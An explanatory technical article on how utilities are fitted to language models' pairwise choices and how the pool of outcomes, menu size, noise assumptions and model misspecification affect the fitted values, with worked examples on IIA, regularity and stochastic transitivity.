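# How the set of outcomes affects the utilities fitted to a language model's choices

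## How utilities are fitted to a language model's choices

In decision theory, a utility is a number that represents how much an agent prefers an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers more. Psychologists and economists have estimated utilities from human choices for about a century, and researchers now apply the same methods to large language models. They ask a model to choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times, fit a utility to each outcome, and interpret the utilities as the model's values.

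An outcome, in this work, is a short text that describes a state of the world or an event. Researchers calculate its utility from the model's choices between it and the other outcomes they included, so a different selection can produce a different utility for the same text. This can happen because the model's choices have changed, or because the calculation gives a different result even though the choices are the same. Telling these cases apart takes a fairly close look at how researchers collect the choices and calculate utilities from them.

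In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure that later studies have copied. They fitted utilities to 23 models and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared willing to give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They calculated that ratio from curves drawn through the fitted utilities, so it depends on how far apart the utilities lie as well as on their order.

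### From a question to a probability

The main experiments use 500 outcomes. The published examples include "You receive a kayak", "You receive \$10" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". Others are a US government shutdown, three hours' work on an infographic about the history of mathematics, a job as a fry cook at McDonald's, and Japanese citizenship for a selection of AIs. The pool is the full set of outcomes in a study. The researchers fit one set of utilities to the whole pool, so outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact are on the same scale.

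Each prompt shows the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, with the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must answer with one letter. It cannot declare a tie or reject both, so the format is called forced choice.

One answer carries little information, because a language model's output is partly random. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one. The draw depends on a setting called temperature. At 0 the model always produces the most probable token, while at 1.0 it draws according to the computed probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues used 1.0 and gave the model each prompt ten times, then swapped the order of the two outcomes and asked ten more times. If the model chooses the kayak over the \$10 in 17 of the 20 answers, the choice probability for that pair is 0.85.

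Probabilities estimated from twenty answers come only in steps of 0.05 and vary by chance. In the NeurIPS version of the paper by Mazeika and colleagues, a program that answered A or B at random had an average "confidence" of 58.7%, because twenty random answers seldom split evenly, while GPT-4o averaged 90.3%. The team also reports that taking more samples per pair made little difference to the fitted utilities.

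When asked to choose between \$3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" regardless of which option came first. With \$10,000 on offer it chose the money in both orders, and with \$1,000 it chose the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model uses "always A" to express indifference, and they average the two orders, which turns such a pair into a 50–50 split. In support, they show that averaging makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting a model's other choices, across a wide range of models. This is a good reason to average but weaker evidence of indifference, since averaging would also improve the fit if the model merely tended to favour one letter whenever its preference was weak. In that case, a model that slightly preferred the car could still answer "A" in both orders, and the pair would still average to 0.5.

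*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses prompts that label each item with a random identifier instead of a fixed A or B, and it words the question in several ways.

A pool of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, too many to ask the model about twenty times each. Mazeika and colleagues queried 8,965 of them. An algorithm chose most of these during the querying, favouring pairs whose utilities seemed close.

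### From probabilities to utilities

Turning choice probabilities into utilities requires a model of how noisy choices arise. A random-utility model gives each option a partly random utility, and the option with the highest drawn value is chosen. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published the idea in 1927. Each outcome has a normally distributed utility with mean μ and variance σ². People usually quote the mean as "the utility".

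The draws for two outcomes x and y are independent, so the difference between them is also normally distributed, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². Outcome x wins whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The common alternative is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each outcome a single score s and no variance of its own:

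$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_x - s_y)}} \qquad\text{or, equally,}\qquad \ln\frac{P(x \succ y)}{P(y \succ x)} = s_x - s_y$$

The logarithm in the second form is the log-odds, measured in nats. A gap of 0.69 nats means odds of 2 to 1.

In the invented example where the kayak beats the \$10 in 17 of 20 answers, the win rate is 0.85. In the Thurstonian model, Φ(z) equals 0.85 when z is about 1.04. If both standard deviations are 1, the denominator is √2, so the kayak's mean must be 1.04 × 1.41 ≈ 1.47 higher than the \$10's. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap is ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 nats. Both gaps correspond to the same win rate, in different units. If the \$10 had a standard deviation of 2 instead, a Thurstonian gap of 1.47 would predict a win rate of only Φ(1.47/√5) ≈ 0.74. When the variances are free, the two means alone don't determine how often the model picks one outcome over the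 other.

Either model can match a single pair exactly, provided neither outcome wins every time. With three outcomes, an exact match may be impossible. Suppose the language model also picks a horse over the kayak 17 times in 20. With standard deviations of 1, the horse's mean is about 2.93 above that of the \$10, and the Thurstonian model predicts that the horse will beat the \$10 in 98% of answers; Bradley-Terry predicts 97%. If the horse won only 15 of 20, no means, variances or scores could reproduce all three results, and the best fit would miss at least one of them. To fit the utilities in the study, an algorithm adjusts all the parameters together until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones. The 500 outcomes require 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each.

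An outcome's fitted utility depends heavily on the other outcomes in the pool, as lopsided pairs show. The model will presumably choose the kayak over the asteroid 20 times out of 20, but that result fits either a large gap in utility or an enormous one. If the pool has outcomes in between, a chain of closer comparisons among them places the asteroid more exactly.

The choices also don't determine the zero point of the utility scale or, in the Thurstonian model, its unit. Adding 5 to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, leaves every predicted probability unchanged. For this reason, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), which fitted utilities over 6,000 tasks separately for each persona that a model adopted, standardised each set of utilities before comparing them.

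*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must answer with a single token, its choice follows a logit rule exactly. Each label receives a raw score, and the log-odds between two labels equal the difference of their scores. This is an argument that the logistic form suits language models especially well, but the rule only relates scores within a single prompt. The Bradley-Terry model makes the much stronger assumption that an outcome keeps the same score in every pair in which it appears, which the way a model produces tokens does not guarantee.

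The choice between the two curves is often a matter of convenience. The LessWrong post *do llms have stable preferences* fits a Bradley-Terry model to a language model's choices among tasks, and notes that Anthropic used Elo scores for a similar purpose in its report on Claude 4. Elo, the chess rating system, uses the same logistic curve with different units.

Mazeika and colleagues tested how well one set of utilities describes a model's choices. They set some pairs of outcomes aside, fitted utilities to the rest, and counted how often the model had mostly picked the outcome with the higher utility in the pairs set aside. The rate was 92.0% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for the random program. GPT-4o would be unlikely to score this high if its choices had no common order. The score is a much weaker test of the distances between utilities, because it checks only the direction of each choice. Predicted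 probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 count as equally correct. The pairs set aside also came from the same 500 outcomes as the pairs used for fitting. The team went on to vary the language and syntax of the prompts, the phrasing of the question, the option labels, and the amount of unrelated software text before the question, but did not vary the pool of outcomes in these checks.

### The pool and the menu

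The menu is the set of options shown together in one prompt. In pairwise elicitation, the menu always has two options, regardless of the pool's size. For example, when GPT-4o chooses between the kayak and the \$10, the prompt includes only those two of the 500 outcomes in the study's pool.

When the researchers put each pair in a fresh prompt, the model's input consists only of the instructions and the two outcomes, and the model has no memory of earlier questions. The prompt about the kayak and the \$10 doesn't mention the asteroid, and adding a 501st outcome to the pool changes neither that prompt nor the probabilities of the model's answers. A second run might give 16 wins instead of 17, but only by chance.

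Adding an outcome can still change the fitted utilities. The new outcome brings new comparisons, some of them with the kayak, and the algorithm has to fit its parameters to the old and new answers together. The kayak's utility may rise or fall, or end up further from that of the \$10, even though the model would choose between them just as before. A reader who sees only the two published utilities cannot tell this from a change of preference.

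Adding a third option to the choice between the kayak and the \$10 changes the prompt, so the model may well answer differently. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the condition that the odds between the first two options stay the same when a third is added. Only an experiment with larger menus can test whether a language model satisfies IIA.

A model's choices depend on its assumptions about the world as well as on the outcomes it is offered. Mazeika and colleagues note that their prompt sets no shared baseline, so a model that already believes cancer has been cured might give a low utility to news of a cure. These assumptions come from the model's training and the wording of the prompt, so changing the set of outcomes does not change them.

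Researchers often change the set of outcomes, even within a single paper. To find out how models regard changes to their own values, Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes in which the model's preference between two existing outcomes is reversed, added them to the base set, and recomputed the utilities for the combined set. To study political values, they used a separate set of 150 policy proposals.

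The method is still used, with many kinds of outcome pools. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with 144 teaching scenarios, consisting of a positive, a neutral and a negative version of each of 48 principles. Autenrieth asked about each of the 10,296 pairs ten times, five times in each order. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, using temperature 0 and presenting pairs in both orders. They kept religions, animals, countries and policies in four separate pools of 136 to 168 outcomes, and on average the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. Because each pool was fitted separately, a model does not necessarily value a policy and a number of rescued pandas equally when both have a utility of 1.5.

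*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) uses the fitted utilities to measure how much further training damages a model. For each pair among 500 items, it takes the fitted probability P that the model chooses one item over the other, then averages |2P − 1| across the pairs. This quantity is 0 when the two choices are equally likely and 1 when the choice is certain. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average for the open-weight model Qwen3-14B fell from 65.3 to 33.4 after training on documents that described an invented behaviour. Comparing two versions of a model on the same 500 items is sound, but the 65.3 itself partly reflects the items, since the same model would have scored lower on a set with many near-ties.

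### Formats in which the model sees more

Asking about one pair of outcomes at a time, with a fresh prompt for each pair, is slow and expensive, and many studies show the model more than two outcomes at once. The table groups the usual formats by what is in the model's context.

| Format | In view when the model answers | Can a new outcome change the answers about old ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice, fresh prompt | Two outcomes | No |
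| Rating of one outcome, fresh prompt | One outcome and the rating scale | No |
| Choice from a larger menu | Three or more outcomes | Yes, if it joins the menu |
| Ranking | The whole list | Yes, if it joins the list |
| List of outcomes rated together | The whole list, and the ratings written so far | Yes, if it joins the list |
| Several questions in one conversation | The current question, and all earlier questions and answers | Yes, if it comes up earlier in the conversation |

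*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for giving questionnaires to language models, distinguishes three formats: "single-item", with a fresh prompt for each question; "battery", with all questions in one prompt; and "sequential", with one question after another in the same conversation. Kreutner and colleagues had ten models play 7,530 respondents to an American election survey and rate their feelings towards various groups from 0 to 100, in all three formats. They measured how far the simulated answers were from the human ones within each demographic group. For the small model Llama-3.2-1B, the distance was 27.5 points with single items and 18.2 with a battery. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, it was 14.7 with single items and 13.6 with a battery. For Gemma-3-4B, the distance was greater with a battery, at 17.6 against 16.4.

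These ratings are by imaginary respondents, and closeness to human answers indirectly measures how far any one answer moved. Still, the answers differed across the three formats, even though the models and questions were the same.

The order of questions in a batch can affect a model's answers, partly because the model writes them as one continuous text, so each answer becomes part of the input for the next. *SCBO* (2026), which describes a method for grouping survey questions, makes this explicit. Experiments in *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggest that order effects can also arise from the internal workings of a model, and that these vary between models, between successive releases, and with the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions). Suppressing the mechanism made the answers less dependent on one another, but in some models it also changed the answers to questions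 asked alone.

When utilities come from one of these formats, adding an outcome can therefore change them in two ways at once. It gives the algorithm more data to fit, and it changes the text the model reads. Comparing the model's raw answers about the old outcomes before and after the addition shows whether its choices changed.

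## What random-utility models require when options are added or removed

Researchers can also use utilities fitted to pairwise choices to predict choices from larger menus. If a language model picks the kayak over the \$10 in 85% of answers, the fitted random-utility model gives a probability that it would pick the kayak from a menu that adds a \$10 book voucher, even if that menu is never tested. The researchers' assumptions about the random part of the utilities determine how much adding the voucher can change the odds of picking the kayak over the \$10.

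All random-utility models satisfy a condition called regularity, as long as the distributions of the utilities stay fixed. Regularity is weaker than independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which only some random-utility models satisfy. The logit model satisfies IIA, but the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's choices violates it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which uses the logit model, makes a common mistake when it calls IIA an axiom that the random utility model implies.

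### Luce's axiom and the logit formula

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced his choice axiom in the book *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Its best-known consequence is IIA. In the form that Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, take from Luce, it compares any two menus S and T that both contain the options x and y:

$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(y \mid S)} = \frac{P(x \mid T)}{P(y \mid T)}$$

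A new option may take any amount of probability from x and y, but it must take from both in proportion to their original probabilities.

The logit model satisfies this condition because of the way it computes probabilities. Each option has a score s, and the probability of choosing x from the menu S is

$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}$$

The probabilities of x and y have the same denominator, which cancels in their ratio and leaves $e^{s_x - s_y}$. The other options appear only in the denominator, so they don't affect the odds of x over y. With only two options, the probability formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

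IIA also implies the logit model, provided that it holds on all menus and no probability is zero. Let $v_i$ be the probability of option i on the largest menu, which contains every option. On any smaller menu, the options must keep the same probability ratios and their probabilities must add up to 1, so each probability is $v_i$ divided by the sum of the v's on that menu. Setting $s_i = \ln v_i$ gives the logit formula.

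In the kayak example, the odds of choosing the kayak over the \$10 are 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.67 to 1. Suppose the language model would also choose the kayak over the book voucher in 85% of answers. When all three options are offered, the logit model predicts that it will choose the kayak 73.9% of the time, and the \$10 and the voucher 13.0% each. The kayak's probability falls by 11 percentage points, but its odds against the \$10 are still about 5.67 to 1.

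### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to this result in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony, and transport economists later retold it with buses. A commuter travels by car half the time and by red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route and timetable, and the commuter doesn't care about the colour. The two buses must have equal probabilities, and IIA requires the car and the red bus to stay equal too, so each of the three gets one third. The commuter would drive less often even though the new bus differs from the old one only in colour.

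It is much more plausible that the car keeps its half and the buses split the other half. The odds of the car against the red bus then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a shift of 0.69 nats.

In a random-utility model, adding a synonym can take choices only from the option it duplicates. Xu and colleagues give an example in which messages guess a person's favourite pet, and the available messages are "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of the people get a reward of 1 from "dog" and 0 from the others, and half get 1 from "cat" or "feline" and 0 from "dog". People choose the message with the highest reward and pick at random if there is a tie. When only "dog" and "cat" are available, each gets half of the choices. With all three, "dog" still gets half and the two synonyms get a quarter each. The random part of the utility is the type of person choosing, and it affects "cat" and "feline" together. In the logit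 model, every option has its own independent noise, so a synonym gets a separate chance of having the highest utility.

Xu and colleagues also describe "soft" models, in which each type of person follows a logit rule and the overall probabilities are averages over the types. They mistakenly list these among the models that satisfy IIA, but in general they don't. Suppose half of people are dog lovers, who give "dog" a score of 10 and the other two options 0, and half are cat lovers, who do the reverse. The average probabilities are almost exactly one half for "dog" and one quarter for each of the others. Removing one of the others changes the ratio between "dog" and the remaining option from about 2:1 to 1:1, which violates IIA even though each type satisfies it.

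The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a different account of such cases. In the theory of Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, an option is a collection of features, called aspects, each with a weight. The chooser picks an aspect with probability proportional to its weight, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Aspects that all the options share make no difference, so for two options the probability depends only on the features that set them apart:

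$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{m(x \text{ without } y)}{m(x \text{ without } y) + m(y \text{ without } x)}$$

Here m is the total weight of the aspects that one option has and the other lacks. Suppose the car's aspects weigh as much as those the two buses share, and the colours weigh almost nothing. Half the time, the commuter picks an aspect of the car and discards both buses. The other half, the commuter picks an aspect the buses share, discards the car, and then chooses between the buses by colour. The car is therefore chosen with probability one half and each bus with probability one quarter.

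Elimination by aspects is a second random-utility model without IIA, even though its choosers don't add up utilities. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) derived it by giving the aspects random utilities with independent extreme-value distributions, and they found that the logit model is a special case.

Luce's axiom and elimination by aspects make different predictions when a menu gains an exact or near copy of an option. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, give both theories' predictions for adding a copy of B to a menu of A and B. Luce's axiom predicts that the log-odds of A against B will stay the same, and that the log-odds of A against B and its copy together will fall by 0.69 nats. Elimination by aspects predicts that the first quantity will rise by 0.69 nats and the second will stay the same. The results for the commercial system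 they tested fell between the two predictions.

### Why the shape of the noise matters

The noise that produces the logit model has a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) includes a short proof of this by Holman and Marley, which can be pictured as a race between alarm clocks.

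Suppose each option has a clock that rings after a random time, and the option whose clock rings first is chosen. Option i's clock rings at a constant rate $v_i$. Regardless of when the first ring comes, the probability that it came from clock i is $v_i$ divided by the sum of all the v's, which is Luce's formula. Adding another clock tends to make the first ring come earlier but doesn't change the existing clocks' chances of ringing first relative to each other. The race becomes a random-utility model if each option's utility is minus the logarithm of its waiting time, so that the earliest clock has the highest utility. That utility equals $\ln v_i$ plus independent Gumbel noise.

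Yellott also proved that if the noise is independent and identically distributed across the options, and the menus include triples as well as pairs, Luce's axiom holds only with Gumbel noise. Normal noise gives almost the same probabilities as Gumbel noise on pairs, but it violates IIA on menus of three. With standard deviations of 1, the normal model gives the kayak 75.8% and the \$10 and the voucher 12.1% each. Adding the voucher raises the kayak's odds against the \$10 from 5.67 to about 6.25, a shift of 0.10 nats in log-odds.

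Outcome-specific variances can make this small shift much larger. Suppose two outcomes have the same mean utility and independent noise, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. On a menu of two, each is chosen half the time. If we add a third outcome with independent noise and the same mean and standard deviation as the steadier one, the more variable outcome is chosen 42.8% of the time and the other two 28.6% each. The log-odds between the original two have moved by 0.40 nats. An outcome needs a higher draw to be chosen from a larger menu, and the more variable outcome gets very high draws more often. Mazeika and colleagues' model, which gives each outcome its own variance, would predict shifts like this if it were applied to larger menus.

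In another illustration of the difference, Yellott considers a person who chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then chooses from a tray with several identical copies of each. The person should presumably be equally likely to end up with coffee both times. The logit model guarantees this, and it is the only model with independent, identically distributed noise that does. In the normal model, offering two copies each of the kayak and the \$10 raises the probability of getting a kayak from 0.85 to about 0.90, because the best of two draws varies less than a single draw, which makes the kayak's lead larger relative to the noise.

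Changing the shape of the noise doesn't solve the problem in Debreu's example, though. A car and two buses with equal means and equal, independent normal noise still get one third of the choices each, by symmetry. The only natural solution is noise that the two buses share, as in the pet example. Giving the car a large variance would also let it keep nearly half of the choices, but then adding a second, identical car to the original pair of one car and one bus would cut the bus's share from a half to little more than a quarter.

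### Regularity

Regularity is the condition that a new option never raises the probability of an option already on the menu:

$$P(x \mid S \cup \{z\}) \le P(x \mid S)$$

In a random-utility model, adding an option z to a choice between x and y cannot make x more likely to be chosen. Whenever x has the highest utility of the three, it also has a higher utility than y, so the probability that x is chosen from all three cannot exceed the probability that it is chosen over y alone. This holds for any noise distribution, even if the options share their noise or have different variances, as long as adding z doesn't change the joint distribution of the utilities of x and y.

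*Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959) studied this general class of random-utility models. Equivalently, the chooser draws a complete ranking of all the options at random and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023), an economics paper on pairwise choice, credits Block and Marschak, along with Falmagne (1978), with working out exactly which choice probabilities such a model can produce when data from all menus are available.

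Adding an option to a menu can change choice probabilities in ways that violate IIA but not regularity. Suppose x and y are each chosen 50% of the time from a menu of two. If adding a third option changes the probabilities to 50% for x, 25% for y and 25% for the new option, the result is a similarity effect, in which the new option's share comes from the option it resembles. This result refutes the logit model but is consistent with many other random-utility models.

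Suppose the results are 48%, 42% and 10%. The log-odds have moved by 0.13 nats in favour of x, and x's share of the answers that went to x or y has risen from 50% to 53%. IIA fails again, but regularity holds because both original options lost probability. If the results are instead 56%, 40% and 4%, x's probability has risen from 50% to 56%, which no random-utility model with fixed distributions can reproduce. Decoy experiments test for this last pattern by adding an option that is clearly worse than x to see whether x becomes more popular. Reporting only the log-odds, or only the split between x and y, would not show that x lost probability in the second result and gained it in the third.

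A violation of regularity can still be explained by assuming that the decoy changed the utility of x itself, because a model in which utilities depend on the menu can fit any result. But a single number per outcome then no longer describes the choices, and researchers would have to specify the menu for each utility.

### What pairs alone can test

Most studies that fit utilities to language models offer only pairs of options, so they can test neither IIA nor regularity. Even a perfect fit of the Bradley-Terry model to every pair would not establish IIA on larger menus. Yellott describes a rather contrived noise distribution that gives the same probabilities as the logit model on all pairs but different probabilities on triples.

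Pairwise data can test how consistent the choices are across three options. Suppose x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time. Three conditions, from weakest to strongest, restrict how often x must beat z:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z more often than the smaller of the two given probabilities, unless all three are equal.
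- Strong stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least as often as the larger of the two, and strictly more often if both are above one half.

Strong transitivity follows whenever the choice probability depends only on the difference between two utilities and rises with it. If x has at least as much utility as y, and y at least as much as z, then the gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps and is at least as large as either. The Bradley-Terry model and the Thurstonian model with equal variances both meet this condition.

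With outcome-specific variances, the probability depends on the gap divided by the standard deviation of the difference, which for x and y is $d_{xy} = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$. These standard deviations behave like distances, in that $d_{xz}$ is never more than $d_{xy} + d_{yz}$. Writing $g_{xy}$ for the gap between the means of x and y, this gives

$$\frac{g_{xy} + g_{yz}}{d_{xz}} \ge \frac{g_{xy} + g_{yz}}{d_{xy} + d_{yz}} \ge \min\left(\frac{g_{xy}}{d_{xy}}, \frac{g_{yz}}{d_{yz}}\right)$$

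The middle term is a weighted average of the two ratios on the right, so it cannot be below the smaller one, which leads to moderate transitivity. The same reasoning covers correlated normal noise and elimination by aspects, as He and Natenzon show. They also prove a converse, that any moderately transitive set of pairwise probabilities fits some model of the form "utility difference divided by distance".

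He and Natenzon illustrate the conditions with an example in which x is chosen over y 60% of the time and y over z 80%. The table adds what particular models imply given the same two numbers.

| Assumption | How often x must beat z |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | Exactly 85.7% |
| Thurstonian model, equal variances | Exactly 86.3% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | More than 80% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity, which outcome-specific variances imply | More than 60% |
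| Weak stochastic transitivity | More than 50% |
| Any random-utility model | At least 40% |

The Bradley-Terry figure comes from multiplying odds of 1.5 and 4 to get 6, which corresponds to a probability of 6/7. Luce's product rule expresses the same requirement without utilities. In three separate choices, the cycle "x over y, y over z, z over x" must be as likely as the reverse cycle. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) describes the product rule as the standard test of the Luce model on pairs, and the choice axiom as the test when all menus are available. The two exact figures in the table are so close that telling them apart would take over ten thousand answers on the third pair, even if the 60% and the 80% were known perfectly.

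If x beat z 70% of the time, both equal-variance models would be wrong, but a Thurstonian model with free variances could fit all three percentages by giving x a standard deviation about 4.3 times that of y and z. If x beat z only 55% of the time, no choice of variances would make the Thurstonian model fit. Some random-utility model could still fit any rate down to 40%. Because x is above y in 60% of rankings and y is above z in 80%, both must hold in at least 40% of rankings, and x is above z in all of those.

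Random-utility models can produce cycles. In the classic case, given by He and Natenzon, the chooser draws one of the rankings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y with equal probability. The chooser then picks x over y, y over z and z over x two thirds of the time each, which violates even weak transitivity.

These conditions explain why no Thurstonian model could fit the earlier example, in which the horse beat the \$10 in only 75% of answers. The other two win rates were both 85%, so moderate transitivity requires the horse to beat the \$10 at least 85% of the time. A less restricted random-utility model can fit all three rates by drawing the ranking horse > kayak > \$10 in 75% of cases, kayak > \$10 > horse in 10%, \$10 > horse > kayak in 10%, and \$10 > kayak > horse in 5%.

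With twenty answers per pair, as in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, one such triple is weak evidence. If the true rate is 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so an observed rate of 70% is quite compatible with a true rate of 80%. A convincing test has to combine many triples or collect many more answers. Moderate transitivity is demanding enough to justify that effort. He and Natenzon count the orderings of pairwise probabilities, without ties, that satisfy weak transitivity. Moderate transitivity allows two thirds of these orderings with three options, less than a quarter with four and less than one in 17 with five.

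In humans, strong transitivity often fails because similar options are easier to compare, so a small advantage shows up more reliably between them. The same probably applies to pools of text outcomes. In an experiment by Tversky and Russo (1969), which He and Natenzon describe, prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. When two rectangles had the same area but different shapes, the inmates chose each half the time. They chose a slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. Strong transitivity would require the second figure to be at least 85% too.

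Outcome-specific variances capture this only in part. In an example from the statistician L. J. Savage, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle does not settle the choice, although the child would always take the bicycle with the bell over the one without. A Thurstonian model can fit these choices by giving the bicycles a small variance and the pony a large one. But if there were also a slightly better pony, which the child always preferred to the first but found just as hard to compare with a bicycle, the ponies would need a small variance too. The model could then no longer fit the child's indecision between a pony and a bicycle. Correlated noise, with one part shared by the bicycles and another shared by the ponies, would fit all of these choices. The model of Mazeika and colleagues cannot, because its noise is independent. A pool that lists several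 amounts of money and several numbers of rescued animals could easily contain groups of similar outcomes like the bicycles and ponies.

The term "independence from irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) has two meanings. One is Luce's condition on the odds across menus. The other appears in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (2006), which cites Tversky and Russo and describes IIA as logically equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity. This must be a separate condition on pairs alone, because the equal-variance normal model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity but violates Luce's condition. In a study that reports a test of "IIA" from pairwise data, the term may have this second meaning.

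### Logits within one prompt and across prompts

Language models appear to settle the matter in favour of the logit model, since they produce tokens by a logit rule. The softmax function turns the raw scores u of the tokens, called logits, into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here τ is the temperature. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that sampling this way is exactly a random-utility model, because adding independent Gumbel noise, multiplied by τ, to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total gives the same probabilities. Economists who study people have to infer utilities from choices and assume a distribution for the noise. With an open-weight model, researchers can read the logits directly, and the sampling procedure determines the noise distribution.

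Within one prompt, IIA always holds. If the prompt labels the kayak A and the \$10 B, the log-odds of "A" against "B" are $(u_A - u_B)/\tau$, regardless of the other tokens' logits. If the prompt also lists the voucher as C, and a developer blocks the token "C" from the output without changing the prompt, the odds of "A" against "B" stay the same.

The softmax form of a language model's output follows from arithmetic and is not evidence about preferences. In the softmax formula the options are tokens, and the outcomes are part of the prompt. Removing the voucher from the menu means removing its text, and the network then computes a new set of logits. The formula allows these to produce any list of positive probabilities, since each logit can equal τ times the logarithm of the desired probability. A language model could pick the kayak half the time from a menu of two and 70% of the time after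 a third option is added. This would violate regularity, even though every answer would still come from an exact logit rule.

The equivalence also depends on the model answering with a single token. If the model writes out its reasoning first, its overall probability of answering "A" is an average over all the texts it might have written, each with its own logits for the answer. An average of logit rules is generally not a logit rule, as the example of the dog and cat lovers showed. The same problem arises when researchers average a pair's probabilities over its two orders.

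*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* accordingly treats IIA across prompts as something to measure. Its test uses financial assets described by their expected return and risk. One prompt offers the assets a and b, and another adds an asset c that has a lower expected return and a higher risk than both. The quantity of interest is the change in the log-odds of a against b:

$$D = \ln\frac{P(a \mid \text{two assets})}{P(b \mid \text{two assets})} - \ln\frac{P(a \mid \text{three assets})}{P(b \mid \text{three assets})}$$

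The paper converts D to an index, $2/(1 + e^{|D|})$, which equals 1 if the odds stay the same and falls to 0.67 if they double or halve. The index was below 1 in the paper's experiments, so the logits changed.

Temperature affects how visible such a movement is. The change in the log-odds equals the change in the logit gap divided by τ, so the two are the same at a temperature of 1. At temperature 0, the added option changes the answers only if it reverses the order of a and b or takes first place itself. An experiment that records one answer per menu at temperature 0 can therefore show no change even when the logit gap has shrunk almost to zero.

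## How a fitted utility can change when no choice has changed

Suppose a language model picks outcome a over outcome b in 60% of its answers, whatever else is in the pool. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to that pair alone puts the utility of a above that of b by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 nats. If researchers then add an outcome c and fit all three together, the gap between a and b may stay at 0.41, nearly double or change sign, depending only on how often a and b each beat c.

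### When the model fits exactly

Removing an outcome doesn't change the gap between the scores of two others if one score per outcome can reproduce all the choice probabilities. Suppose the language model chooses a over b in 60% of answers, and b over c in 60%. The odds are 1.5 for each pair, so the Bradley-Terry model multiplies them to get 2.25 and predicts that a will beat c in 69.2% of answers. If the language model does choose a over c at that rate, scores spaced 0.41 apart match all three pairs, and deleting c doesn't change the gap between a and b.

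Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) prove a general version of this in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the estimated scores converge to the true ones as the number of answers grows, however unevenly the researchers spread their questions over the pairs. Two large studies with different pools should then give the same estimate of the gap between a and b, apart from sampling error.

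The theorem assumes that a finite best fit exists, which also depends on the pool. For every way of dividing the outcomes into two groups, some outcome in each group must have beaten one in the other. If an asteroid impact loses every comparison, this condition fails and the impact's best-fitting score is minus infinity. Its score becomes finite if the pool also contains other disasters that it sometimes beats and that sometimes beat milder outcomes. A penalty on large scores also keeps them finite. But a fixed penalty has less effect as each outcome gains comparisons, so it can make the gaps between scores grow with the pool even when the utility model is correct.

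### When the fit is a compromise

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true choice probabilities. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, writes the fit as the set of scores with the lowest average loss over the pairs in the data, where the loss measures how far each prediction is from the observed win rate. If the scores cannot match every pair, minimizing the average loss means matching some pairs less closely to match others better. A new outcome adds pairs to this average, which can change the scores of the existing outcomes.

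With the same number of answers for every pair, the best Bradley-Terry scores satisfy one equation for each outcome i:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j) = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The left side is the sum of the outcome's observed win rates against all the others, and the right side is the sum of its predicted win rates. The two sums must be equal, but the observed and predicted rates for any one pair can differ.

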